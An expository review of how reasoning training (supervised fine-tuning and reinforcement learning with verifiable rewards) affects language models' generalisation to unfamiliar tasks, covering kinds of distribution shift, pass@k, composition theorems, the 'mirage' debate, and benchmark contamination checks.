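# Reasoning training and out-of-distribution generalisation in language models

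## Reasoning training and the kinds of unseen task

A language model predicts text one word or piece of a word at a time. Reasoning training teaches the model to write useful intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Most of this training uses mathematics and programming problems, because a computer can check the answers. The question of out-of-distribution generalisation is whether the training also helps with tasks unlike those the model practised on.

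A model's scores on the subject it trained on can't show whether it learned a general method. Suppose a model has trained on ten thousand equations and now solves new ones. It may have learned a method that would also work on longer equations or on an equation within a physics problem, or it may have learned answer patterns that fit little beyond the training questions. Either would let it solve more equations from the same textbook, so the difference shows only when something about the task changes. Researchers often don't test for this. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes training by automatically checked rewards as the standard recipe for multi-step reasoning and tool use, and notes that most open work trains on one domain, usually code or mathematics, and reports gains in that domain.

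### From text prediction to written reasoning

The starting point is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of asking a base model for the capital of France. The model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" and then ask the same about Italy, since a list of questions is a plausible continuation. It may well have learned the capital of France without having learned to answer questions.

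Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies that habit through examples. Each example pairs a question X with a model answer Y, and training raises the probability of every token of Y, given the question and the tokens before it. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write the quantity to minimise as

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \log P(Y_t \mid X, Y_{<t})\Big]$$

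In reasoning training, Y contains the worked steps as well as the result. The sum weights all tokens equally, so a stock phrase such as "let us check" counts as much as the digit that decides the answer. This trains the model to copy someone else's solution and provides no feedback on whether its own attempts would have worked.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the developer provides questions and an automatic check, but no worked steps. The model writes its own complete attempts, called rollouts, and the check returns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In one of Lambert's examples, the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, and the checking program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the check runs the program against unit tests. This basic form doesn't reward the steps themselves, so muddled reasoning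 that happens to reach 77 still receives a 1.

A common RLVR algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}}{\mathrm{std}}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. A positive advantage pushes up the probability of the tokens in that attempt, and a negative one pushes it down. Take four attempts, one of them correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.433, so the correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. (Software that computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in the denominator gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead.)

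If all four attempts are wrong, or all four are correct, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the question gives no signal. So with a plain right-or-wrong reward, GRPO can learn only from questions that the model already solves some of the time. DAPO, a later variant that Lambert describes, filters out the other questions. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to lopsided groups. A lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65, while each success gets +1 when four of the eight attempts succeed. This is a bias, though Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard question may be what the model should learn from.

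Developers usually combine the two methods. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces the sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1, an early open reasoning model. Its developers found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text in mixed languages, and that a first round of SFT fixed these problems. Training methods have since become more complex, and some developers now train ten or more specialist models and merge their skills into one. This makes it hard to attribute a released model's behaviour to any single method.

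Reasoning training is also easy to confuse with two other ways of getting better answers, prompting and extra computation at the time of answering. A user who adds "Let's think step by step", the cue that Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) quote in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, gets intermediate steps without changing the model's parameters. Extra computation can mean a longer chain of thought or many attempts at the same question. The three are hard to separate in practice because models tend to write far more tokens per answer after heavy reinforcement learning. If a trained model uses 8,000 tokens on a problem and outperforms its base model, which uses 300, some of the improvement may be due to the extra computation, and a fair test would let the base model use a similar amount.

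### What counts as unseen

A held-out question is one that was not used in training. An in-distribution question comes from the same source as the training questions and is produced by the same process. An out-of-distribution (OOD) question differs from the training questions in some stated way, such as rule, length or subject.

A held-out question is not necessarily OOD. For example, a researcher might generate 10,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, set aside 1,000 at random, and train a model on the rest. The held-out sums match the training sums in length, wording and operation. A high score on them shows that the model has done more than memorise 9,000 answers, but not whether it can add four-digit numbers.

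Language researchers tested generalisation with this kind of random split for decades, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. Systems reached human-level scores, but many studies then found that they failed when the genre, the sentence length or the phrasing of the task changed.

Whether a task is out of distribution also depends on which training data it is compared with. Hupkes and colleagues separate shifts relative to the fine-tuning data from shifts relative to the pretraining data, the huge body of text used to train the base model. A chemistry question can be absent from a model's reasoning training but similar to much of its pretraining data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) says that true OOD data is hard to define for models pretrained on so much text, so it begins with a model trained from scratch on simple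 children's stories. These contain almost no spelling mistakes, which makes typos almost entirely new to the model. Researchers cannot control the pretraining data of a large commercial model in this way, and contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, makes it even harder to establish that a task is new. In research on reasoning training, OOD therefore usually means new relative to the reasoning examples, not to all the data the model was trained on.

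One could try to replace the vague word "unlike" with a number. Zhao and colleagues use the total variation distance Δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any one set of examples. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. They prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{test loss} \le \text{training loss} + 2B\Delta + \text{a sampling term}$$

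where B is the largest possible loss. The bound is correct but weak. At Δ = 0.5 the middle term already equals B, so the formula allows any result whatever; it permits failure under a large shift without predicting it. And Δ ignores what kind of change has taken place. Putting every test question in a new template can push Δ to 1 just as surely as moving from algebra to law, although nobody would call those equally hard. Zhao and colleagues themselves go on to split the distance into task, length and format.

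It helps to specify how the test task differs from the training tasks. The table lists six such shifts, ordered roughly by how much of the training task remains. Two of the examples come from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a mathematics benchmark that pairs each training set with separate in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) tests.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
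| New instance | Only the particular question | Another three-digit sum |
| Changed rule | One rule of a familiar task | A card game whose picture cards take new values |
| Longer or harder version | The size of the problem or the number of steps | Counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one |
| New combination of known skills | How familiar steps fit together | The greatest common divisor of two polynomials, after separate practice on divisors of whole numbers and on roots of polynomials |
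| New subject | The field of knowledge | Science questions after training on mathematics |
| New kind of task | What the model has to do | Operating software over many steps after training on written problems |

The new instance is the ordinary held-out case, not an OOD one. The other rows are ordered only roughly by difficulty, since a model that copes well with an unfamiliar subject may still fail at a very long multiplication. Some items also fit more than one row. In one of Sun and colleagues' pairs, the training problem asks how many five-letter words can be formed from a few letters, and listing the cases works. The test problem asks the same for words of length n. Its neat solution uses a different strategy, deliberately counting too many words and subtracting the excess, although the problem looks like a harder version of the same exercise.

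Authors also disagree about where OOD begins. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, count a new combination of familiar steps as OOD. Their example is a model that has learned to translate English to French and French to German and must now translate English to German. Zhao and colleagues put new combinations at a separate level between in-distribution and fully OOD tests. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "OOD generalisation" because they tested different things.

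*CrossEnv* (2026) separately tests several kinds of shift in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Its training tasks needed at most 14 tool calls. The tests covered unseen combinations of familiar environments, longer workflows of 16–18 and 24–28 calls, and outside tasks less similar to the training data. Models of all three sizes beat their base models on the new combinations. On the longer workflows, the two larger models improved from the first stage of training to the last, but the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, got worse late in training, a decline that a single averaged OOD score would have hidden.

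### Measuring a gain

Accuracy normally means the chance that one attempt is correct. A model may also be able to solve a problem but do so rarely, and for that researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. When the success rate of a single attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives the formula

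$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a p = 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that all k = 128 attempts fail is 0.99^128, or about 28%. Its pass@128 is therefore about 72%, compared with a pass@1 of 1%.

In practice p is unknown, and plugging an estimate of it into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random selection of k from those n would contain no success:

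$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The correction can be large. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, the simple formula puts pass@100 at 63% and the corrected one at 75%.

Chen and colleagues explain that pass@k corresponds to having an oracle who already knows the tests pick the best of k attempts, so a high score does not mean that a user would get the right answer. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure from code to other checkable tasks and treats it as a sign of what a model could solve. Lucky guesses can inflate the score, and on a four-option multiple-choice question, blind guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99%. Passing a full set of unit tests by luck is much less likely, and mathematics falls somewhere in between. Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for grade-school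 problems that a base model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound chain for 24 of 25. This eases the concern about guessing on problems of that type, but it would not carry over to multiple choice.

Whichever score a study uses, it has to compare familiar with unfamiliar tasks. The generalisation gap, which is the score on the familiar test minus the score on the unfamiliar one, is a simple summary of that comparison, but it can mislead. The invented scores below are for an untrained model and for the same model after two different kinds of training.

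| | Familiar test | Unfamiliar test | Gap | Gain on familiar | Gain on unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50 | 55 | −5 | | |
| Method A | 90 | 60 | 30 | +40 | +5 |
| Method B | 80 | 65 | 15 | +30 | +10 |

The untrained model has the lowest score on both tests, yet it would rank best if generalisation were judged by the gap alone. Method A has the widest gap because it raised the familiar score much more than the unfamiliar score, which still rose by 5 points. The untrained model's gap of −5 suggests that the unfamiliar test was slightly easier to begin with, in which case a gap of zero has no special meaning here. Gains over the untrained model are a more direct measure, and they show that method B helps more on unfamiliar tasks and method A helps more on familiar ones.

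Researchers on image recognition ran into the same problem some years earlier. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) credits Taori and colleagues in 2020 with a measure called effective robustness. It is how much better a new model does on the shifted test than its familiar-test accuracy would predict, based on a trend fitted across many ordinary models. This removes the part of the score that reflects a better model overall. However, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) points out that a treatment can look effective by this measure while lowering both accuracies, and so also reports relative robustness, the change in shifted-test accuracy against the untreated model.

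A low baseline can also exaggerate the gain in reasoning. Hou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on mathematics with RLVR. Its average mathematics score rose from 42.7 to 50.9, and its average over twelve general reasoning tasks rose more, from 33.8 to 43.8. But the base model scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing would earn about 10. A score that low probably reflects, at least in part, answers that the grading program couldn't read. After training the model scored 45.7, and some of that increase may come from learning to state answers in the expected form. Showing the base model a few correctly formatted examples would help to separate this effect from better reasoning.

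A claim that reasoning training generalises therefore needs a named shift, the untrained model's score on the same test, and a comparison with training that leaves out the reasoning. Studies most easily skip this comparison, but without it, a gain might come entirely from extra practice on the questions. The cleanest comparison is with a second copy of the model trained on the same questions with the written steps removed. Liang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on artificial sequence puzzles. Models trained with written steps solved longer, unseen combinations, while models trained without them did not learn how the operations combine.

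## How written steps can carry a model to new problems

A new problem can consist of familiar steps. A particular sum of two forty-digit numbers has probably never appeared in any textbook, but each column involves only two digits and a carry, which are common in addition exercises. A model that writes out the columns works through forty familiar steps instead of having to produce the total of an unfamiliar sum at once. This is the main theoretical reason to expect reasoning training to help with new tasks, but it applies only if the new task breaks down into steps the model already knows.

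### Why the errors come from the steps

Liang and colleagues turn the idea into a theorem. In their setting the model never sees the target task whole. The training data contain no complete worked solutions and no questions paired with final answers, only single steps, each of which pairs the current state of a problem with the next piece of text. At test time the model reads the starting state, writes k tokens, appends them to the state, and repeats this T times. The same predictor makes every step, and the last step gives the answer. Then

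$$R_{\text{final}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2}\,\sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i$$

where R_final is the expected loss on the final answer, R_i is the expected loss at step i when everything before it is correct, and B is the largest possible loss. The multiplier depends on the number of tokens per step and not on the number of steps.

The proof is based on the first mistake in a chain. Every state before that mistake is correct, so the inputs are still familiar to the model and its loss on them counts towards R_i. The model always writes its most probable token, so if that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half. The loss is then at least log 2 on that token and at least (log 2)/k on average over the step. Multiplying this average loss by Bk/log 2 gives at least B, which is the largest the final loss can be.

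The bound is a weak forecast of accuracy. With ten tokens per step, it rules anything out only when the step losses add up to less than 0.069, or about 0.0035 per step in a chain of twenty. It is more useful for showing where errors can come from, because it implies that a model that makes no errors on the familiar steps will also make none on the new problem they make up.

The multiplier does not depend on T, but the sum still has T terms. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error and any error makes the final answer wrong, a chain of 20 steps fails about 18% of the time (1 − 0.99^20), and a chain of 100 steps fails about 63% of the time. To keep the failure rate at 20 steps down to 5%, the model would need a step error rate of about 0.26%. Liang and colleagues construct a task that behaves exactly like this, which proves that no argument could remove the growth in error with chain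 length in general. A model that notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them can fail less often than this formula predicts.

The R_i are true averages over all possible steps, and a developer can only estimate them from n training examples per step. Estimating each step separately gives an uncertainty of order 1/√n per step, or T/√n over all T steps. But because the same predictor handles every step, the developer can pool the nT examples. The average uncertainty is then of order 1/√(nT), and multiplying by T gives √(T/n). Going from 5 steps to 20 doubles this term instead of quadrupling it. This slower growth depends on having n examples for every step. With a fixed total of N examples, the term becomes T/√N, which is linear in T again.

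All this assumes that the steps are familiar. If they differ from the training steps, the bound gains a term for each one, equal to the largest difference in loss between training steps and target steps that any predictor of the given type could have. For example, a model trained on addition in base ten may make a mistake in any column of a base-eight sum, and writing out the columns won't prevent this.

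### Tests with symbol puzzles and school mathematics

Liang and colleagues tested the theory on Atom-Task, the sequence puzzles mentioned earlier. Each puzzle gives a string written in an alphabet of six Greek letters and a list of operations to carry out in order: reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs, double each letter, remove consecutive duplicates, or move the first letter to the end. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on short lists and tested it on longer ones. Each training set held about 5,000 operations in total, so sets with longer lists had fewer puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

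| Training puzzles | Written steps | 3 operations | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 operation | Yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 operations | Yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 and 5 operations | Yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 1 operation | No | 10.9 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 operations | No | 75.9 | 30.2 | 11.0 | 5.1 |
| 3 and 5 operations | No | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

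Written steps make a very large difference. A model with no practice beyond three operations still solves most puzzles with nine, though its accuracy falls faster than a constant error rate per step would predict. It solved 99.3% of three-operation puzzles. If its steps had stayed equally reliable, it would have solved 98% of nine-operation puzzles, but it solved 79%. For the model trained on single operations, the same calculation predicts 77%, and the actual figure was 22%. The steps must get harder as the chain grows, which means they have shifted in the theorem's sense. This may be because the list of pending operations is longer and repeated doubling stretches the string.

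To test new combinations more directly, Liang and colleagues left one operation out of all the multi-step puzzles but kept it in the single-step ones. The model then had to use it in chains of nine operations. With written steps, accuracy ranged from 66.7% when the missing operation was doubling to 87.1% when it was reversal, compared with less than 10% in every case without written steps.

Each written step must also record enough information for the next one. In the standard format, each line states the remaining operations and the current string before giving the result. When Liang and colleagues removed this information, average accuracy hardly changed on three operations (from 96.9% to 95.6%) but fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven. We would expect this from the theorem, which assumes that each state contains everything the next step needs. Errors in the steps did less damage than missing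 information. With errors planted in a fifth of the training steps, the model trained on three operations still solved 90.7% of the seven-operation puzzles.

The evidence from ordinary mathematics is weaker. Liang and colleagues trained two models on 30,000 problems from MetaMathQA, a collection of worked mathematics problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Llama2-7B's score rose from 2.5% to 39.1% when the training problems included written steps, and to 8.2% when they didn't. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 64.4% to 79.2% with steps and fell to 19.4% without them. Choosing training problems that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer changed these scores by less than 3 points. However, the two collections are related, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, so the shift is mild.

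Qwen2.5-3B could already solve most of the problems, but it did worse after training on bare answers taught it to stop writing steps. In both experiments, the models trained without steps also wrote none at test time, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of learning from steps from the effect of using them.

Both experiments used pretrained models, which may already have learned to combine operations in general. Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, ruled this out by training a small GPT-2-type model from scratch on invented facts. Each fact links two of 2,000 entities by one of 200 relations, as a country is linked to its capital. A two-step question chains two facts together. In training, 5% of the facts appeared only on their own, never in a chain. The model answered questions that chained these facts together almost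 perfectly if its training on other chains included the intermediate entity, but failed if that training gave only final answers.

Models may also be able to generalise to new problems without written steps. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar model that eventually reached complete accuracy on such combinations without writing anything down, after a change in the distribution of its training data. The improvement came late in a long training run, a pattern known as grokking, in which accuracy on unseen cases rises well after the model has fitted its training examples.

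### The case that the reasoning is a mirage

Zhao and colleagues reach a much bleaker conclusion from experiments that look rather similar. Their test environment, DataAlchemy, uses strings of two to six letters and two main operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, so that APPL becomes NCCY. The other moves the first letter to the end, so that APPL becomes PPLA. Each problem consists of a string and a sequence of operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer. Zhao and colleagues trained models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and changed the task, length or format at test time.

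The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on familiar combinations of operations. When they had practised replace–replace, replace–move and move–replace and then had to do move–move, they got 0.01% right. They wrote the correct intermediate string and then gave a wrong answer, apparently because they continued as in the most similar sequence they knew. Even the 0.01% was luck, because replacing and moving give the same result for a string such as ANAN, and no successes remained once Zhao and colleagues excluded such cases. Of the 456,976 four-letter strings, 26 (0.006%) have this property, so coincidence alone accounts for a score of that size.

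Models also gave correct answers with wrong steps. After training on replace–move only, they answered every move–replace problem correctly but always wrote the wrong intermediate string. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the result, so the models could apply them in the order they had learned and still be correct. When Zhao and colleagues introduced reversal, whose order relative to moving does matter, accuracy on the swapped sequence fell to zero for both steps and answers.

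Changes in length did similar damage. Models trained on four-letter strings got none of the three-letter or five-letter problems right, and tended to add or drop letters to match the length in their training data. Inserting, deleting or altering tokens in the question steadily lowered accuracy. But some of these changes alter the problem itself as well as its format. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, deleting a token removes the second of two operations, and the model fails by writing an answer that is too long.

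Large pretrained models did no better after fine-tuning on DataAlchemy problems. On new combinations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both models scored 100% on two-step problems, 0% on one-step problems, and at most 0.3% on three-step problems. With noise in 5% of the question, LLaMA3-8B's score fell to 32% and Qwen3-14B's to 10%.

### Whether the two findings conflict

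The composition argument does not cover some of Zhao and colleagues' tests. In their hardest task shift, the model is trained on only one operation and tested on only the other. The second operation's symbol has no meaning to a model trained from scratch, and no method of reasoning could supply one. A score of zero is therefore unavoidable, which is consistent with the extra term for changed steps in Liang and colleagues' bound.

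The failure on the move–move test is harder to dismiss, because both operations had appeared in both positions and the argument from familiar steps implies that the model should succeed. The most likely explanation is that training included only three combinations. A model can learn a separate rule for each, and one of those rules could be that a chain beginning with a move ends with a replacement. That rule fits all the training data and produces the observed failure, in which the first step is correct and the second is wrong. Yao and colleagues' 200 relations allow 40,000 ordered pairs, so learning a separate rule for each pair would be much harder than learning the steps.

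In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how many different tasks a model must practise before it can solve unseen ones. Each task has k secret positions in a string of d zeros and ones, and the answer is whether the number of ones in those positions is odd. The model must infer the positions from solved examples. Without written steps, it does little better than chance on unseen tasks, however many it has practised. With steps, it records the running result after each secret position, so it can identify the positions one at a time instead of all at once. For d = 15 and k = 7, practising with steps on 122 of the 6,435 possible tasks gave over 95% accuracy on the others.

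They also prove more generally that if a task consists of T steps with D options each, about D ln(100DT) random tasks out of the D^T possible ones are enough for a suitable learner. That many are enough because, with at least 99% probability, they include every option at every step. The chance that a given option never occurs at a given step is at most 1/(100DT), and there are DT combinations of option and step.

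Gaps in this coverage matter more than the number of unseen tasks. Abedsoltan and colleagues removed from training every task that used positions 4 and 6 together, and the model still scored 96.2% on those tasks. When they removed every task with position 5 in second place, accuracy on those tasks fell to 45.6%, or chance level. The model had trained on a full range of other tasks, but it did not transfer a step from one place in the chain to another. The composition argument therefore holds only if the model treats a step as the same step wherever it occurs, which training doesn't guarantee.

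The failures of the large pretrained models at new lengths still seem to contradict Atom-Task directly. The amount of training may partly explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned for 24,000 updates of 128 examples, about 3 million examples in all. Liang and colleagues showed their model 1,666 three-step puzzles three times each, about 5,000 examples in all. Millions of repetitions of a single two-step template could well teach a model that every answer takes two steps, even if it could count steps before. The set-ups also differ in other ways, so this remains a conjecture. Varying the amount of training on otherwise identical puzzles could test it.

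Some critics reject the comparison with real reasoning models altogether. Goedecke makes three objections in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a reply on a personal blog. First, applying fixed operations to letters is computation, with no alternatives to weigh and no occasion to write "wait" and try something else. Second, a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to show what larger ones can do. Third, people also reason badly outside their own field, so anyone who claims that the models' reasoning is unreal needs to compare it with human reasoning.

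The objection about size is now much weaker, since the current version of the paper reports the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and up to 14 billion with pretraining. The first objection is better, because the assumption that every error is fatal doesn't hold for a model that can check and revise its work. But it applies to Atom-Task as well, and a failure to carry out two known operations in a row would still be a serious weakness. The human comparison matters for whether to call the process reasoning, but much less for whether training transfers.

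Small models trained from scratch are useful because researchers know exactly what was in the training data. Yao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used GPT-type models with written steps, but only Yao and colleagues had success, so neither the architecture nor the written steps alone can determine the outcome. The results can't show how often a large pretrained model will fail, because its training text already included an enormous variety of combinations. "Mirage" is therefore too strong as a general verdict, although the experiments do refute the idea that a model that writes correct-looking steps must have learned to combine them freely.

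### Learning the steps from final answers alone

In all these experiments the training data showed the model what steps to write. RLVR rewards the model only for whether its final answer is correct, and Liang and colleagues' theory doesn't cover it. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that this reward can be enough to teach step-by-step reasoning, provided the training data include enough simple examples.

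Their task lists the links of two separate chains, each with n points, and names a starting point on one of them. The model must name the last point of that chain. It may write other points first, but the attempt ends when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is on the correct chain and 0 otherwise. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for chains of every length without writing intermediate steps. But a model that wandered back and forth along the correct chain for thousands of points before reaching the end would get the same reward as one that went straight there.

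Ran-Milo and colleagues show that training nevertheless leads to the direct route. If a fixed share of the examples start within a few links of the end, the model learns to move forward one link at a time from any starting point, with probability as close to 1 as desired. This takes training time that grows no faster than n². If every example instead starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with n.

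The difference comes from how closely the reward depends on the quality of the steps. At first the model has only a slight preference for moving forward, and it often jumps to an unrelated point. From a distant start, it will almost certainly jump before it reaches an end, and after that both ends are equally likely. About half of the attempts therefore earn a reward, almost regardless of the quality of their steps. One link from the end, a single forward move earns the reward, so training reinforces that move. Because the same weights control every move, what the model learns near the end applies along the whole chain. As in Liang and colleagues' theorem, the skill carries over to longer problems because all the steps share one predictor.

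The proof concerns a very simplified model with one layer and linear attention, trained with exact gradients on the attention weights only. Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in small experiments without most of these restrictions, and also in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a pretrained model. They trained Qwen on systems of arithmetic equations in which one variable depends on others, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. On test problems of difficulty 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy after training only on problems of that difficulty, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 15. It still reached 91.6% after training on a mixture of difficulties 1 to 10, all easier than the test problems.

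Training on easier problems worked much better than training on the target problems. Simple examples also helped substantially when Ran-Milo and colleagues held the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems fixed, so greater variety alone is unlikely to explain the benefit. On a version of the task with a single line of dependencies, the model traced the line back from the requested variable and then calculated forward in 98 of 100 correct solutions, although no training example had shown this procedure. Training only on very simple problems failed on the hard test, so the easy examples helped only in combination with harder ones.

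## Telling generalisation from memorised answers

Most studies of large pretrained models use public benchmarks, unlike the experiments with letter strings and invented facts. Many benchmark questions have been on the web for years, often next to worked solutions. A model whose pretraining data included them may give an answer that it could not have derived.

Recall can raise a score during training even though the model memorised the answers beforehand. Training can teach a base model to write its answers, including memorised ones, in a format that the grading program can read, as may have happened with the MMLU-Pro scores discussed earlier. That benchmark alone cannot distinguish the resulting gain from an improvement in reasoning.

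Memorisation is a matter of degree. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), an early attempt to measure it against real pretraining data, defined it as the correlation between the distribution of a model's outputs and that of its pretraining text, which it estimated from counts of short word sequences. Most later checks are cruder and test whether a model has stored a particular question with its answer.

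### Completing a truncated question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) cut benchmark questions short and let models continue them. One problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition questions, was cut after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, completed the question exactly, asking when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, made up a different question about divisors.

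The table gives the percentage of questions for which each model reproduced the rest of the question exactly after seeing the first 60%. AMC and AIME are American school competitions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
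| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The top rows are hard to explain unless questions leaked into Qwen's training data. If Qwen were just good at guessing how mathematics questions end, it would also have had some success on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which appeared after its release. Qwen shows almost no sign of recalling MinervaMath, an older benchmark, so age alone does not make a benchmark suspect.

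Wu and colleagues also counted correct answers to the truncated questions. Given 60% of the text of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 53.6% right, compared with 72.2% on complete questions, so it kept about three quarters of its score. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, fell from 43.6% to 15.0%, keeping about a third. The base model, Llama3.1-8B, got 2.4% of the truncated questions right, but it is a less useful comparison because it got only 1.6% of the complete questions right in the same set-up and so had almost no score to lose.

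The completion test detects questions stored word for word but misses paraphrases, translations, and solutions memorised without the question. Later training can also hide memorisation. Wu and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 questions and the post-trained version only 7.4%, presumably because post-training teaches a model to answer text instead of continuing it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports that contamination-detector scores were mostly lower after reinforcement learning. A clean result for a finished reasoning model is therefore weak evidence against contamination, and it is better to test its base model.

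### Questions the model cannot have seen

Questions written after a model's training cut-off rule out word-for-word recall, provided the dates are right. A low score on them is harder to interpret, because the new questions may also be more difficult. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 and 7.0% on LiveMathBench, but LiveMathBench is much harder, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also dropped, from 43.6% to 3.0%. Difficulty can also differ between two years of the same competition. Averaged over 16 attempts per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 18.3% on AIME 2024 to 6.9% on AIME 2025, and the Llama model fell from 5.4% to 0.4%. Each AIME set also has only 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points.

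This check also stops working over time. AIME 2025 was published after Qwen2.5 was trained, but a 2026 model's training data may well include it. Hidden test sets, such as those of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, stay out of training data for longer. A newly worded question can also closely resemble many older ones, and checking its date cannot detect this.

A program can also generate the problems. Wu and colleagues built their RandomCalculation set by combining whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using the four basic operations. They produced 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. A model could not have memorised the answers, but such a set tests a narrow skill, and the new problems may still be of a kind the model has practised extensively. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a model to find the inputs of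 string functions. It scored about 90% on newly generated problems with unseen functions, but 6% on functions whose inputs and outputs differed in length.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Doubts about reported gains grew after Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, unexpectedly improved a model's accuracy with random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, assigning rewards at random regardless of its answers. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for training with correct rewards. Other model families, such as Llama3 and OLMo2, often gained nothing. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the gains also largely vanished on AIME 2025.

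Wu and colleagues suspected recall and repeated the experiment on RandomCalculation, with 700 training problems and 300 test problems at each of two lengths, 5 and 10 steps. The answers have long decimals, so an all-or-nothing check would almost never pay out. They gave partial credit instead. For an answer a and a true value b, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

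$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

An answer of 100.2 when the true value is 100 earns about 0.90.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and ended up scoring higher than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought marginal gains at most, which faded as the problems grew from 5 steps to 10. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined performance. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from leaked answers rather than superior mathematical ability.

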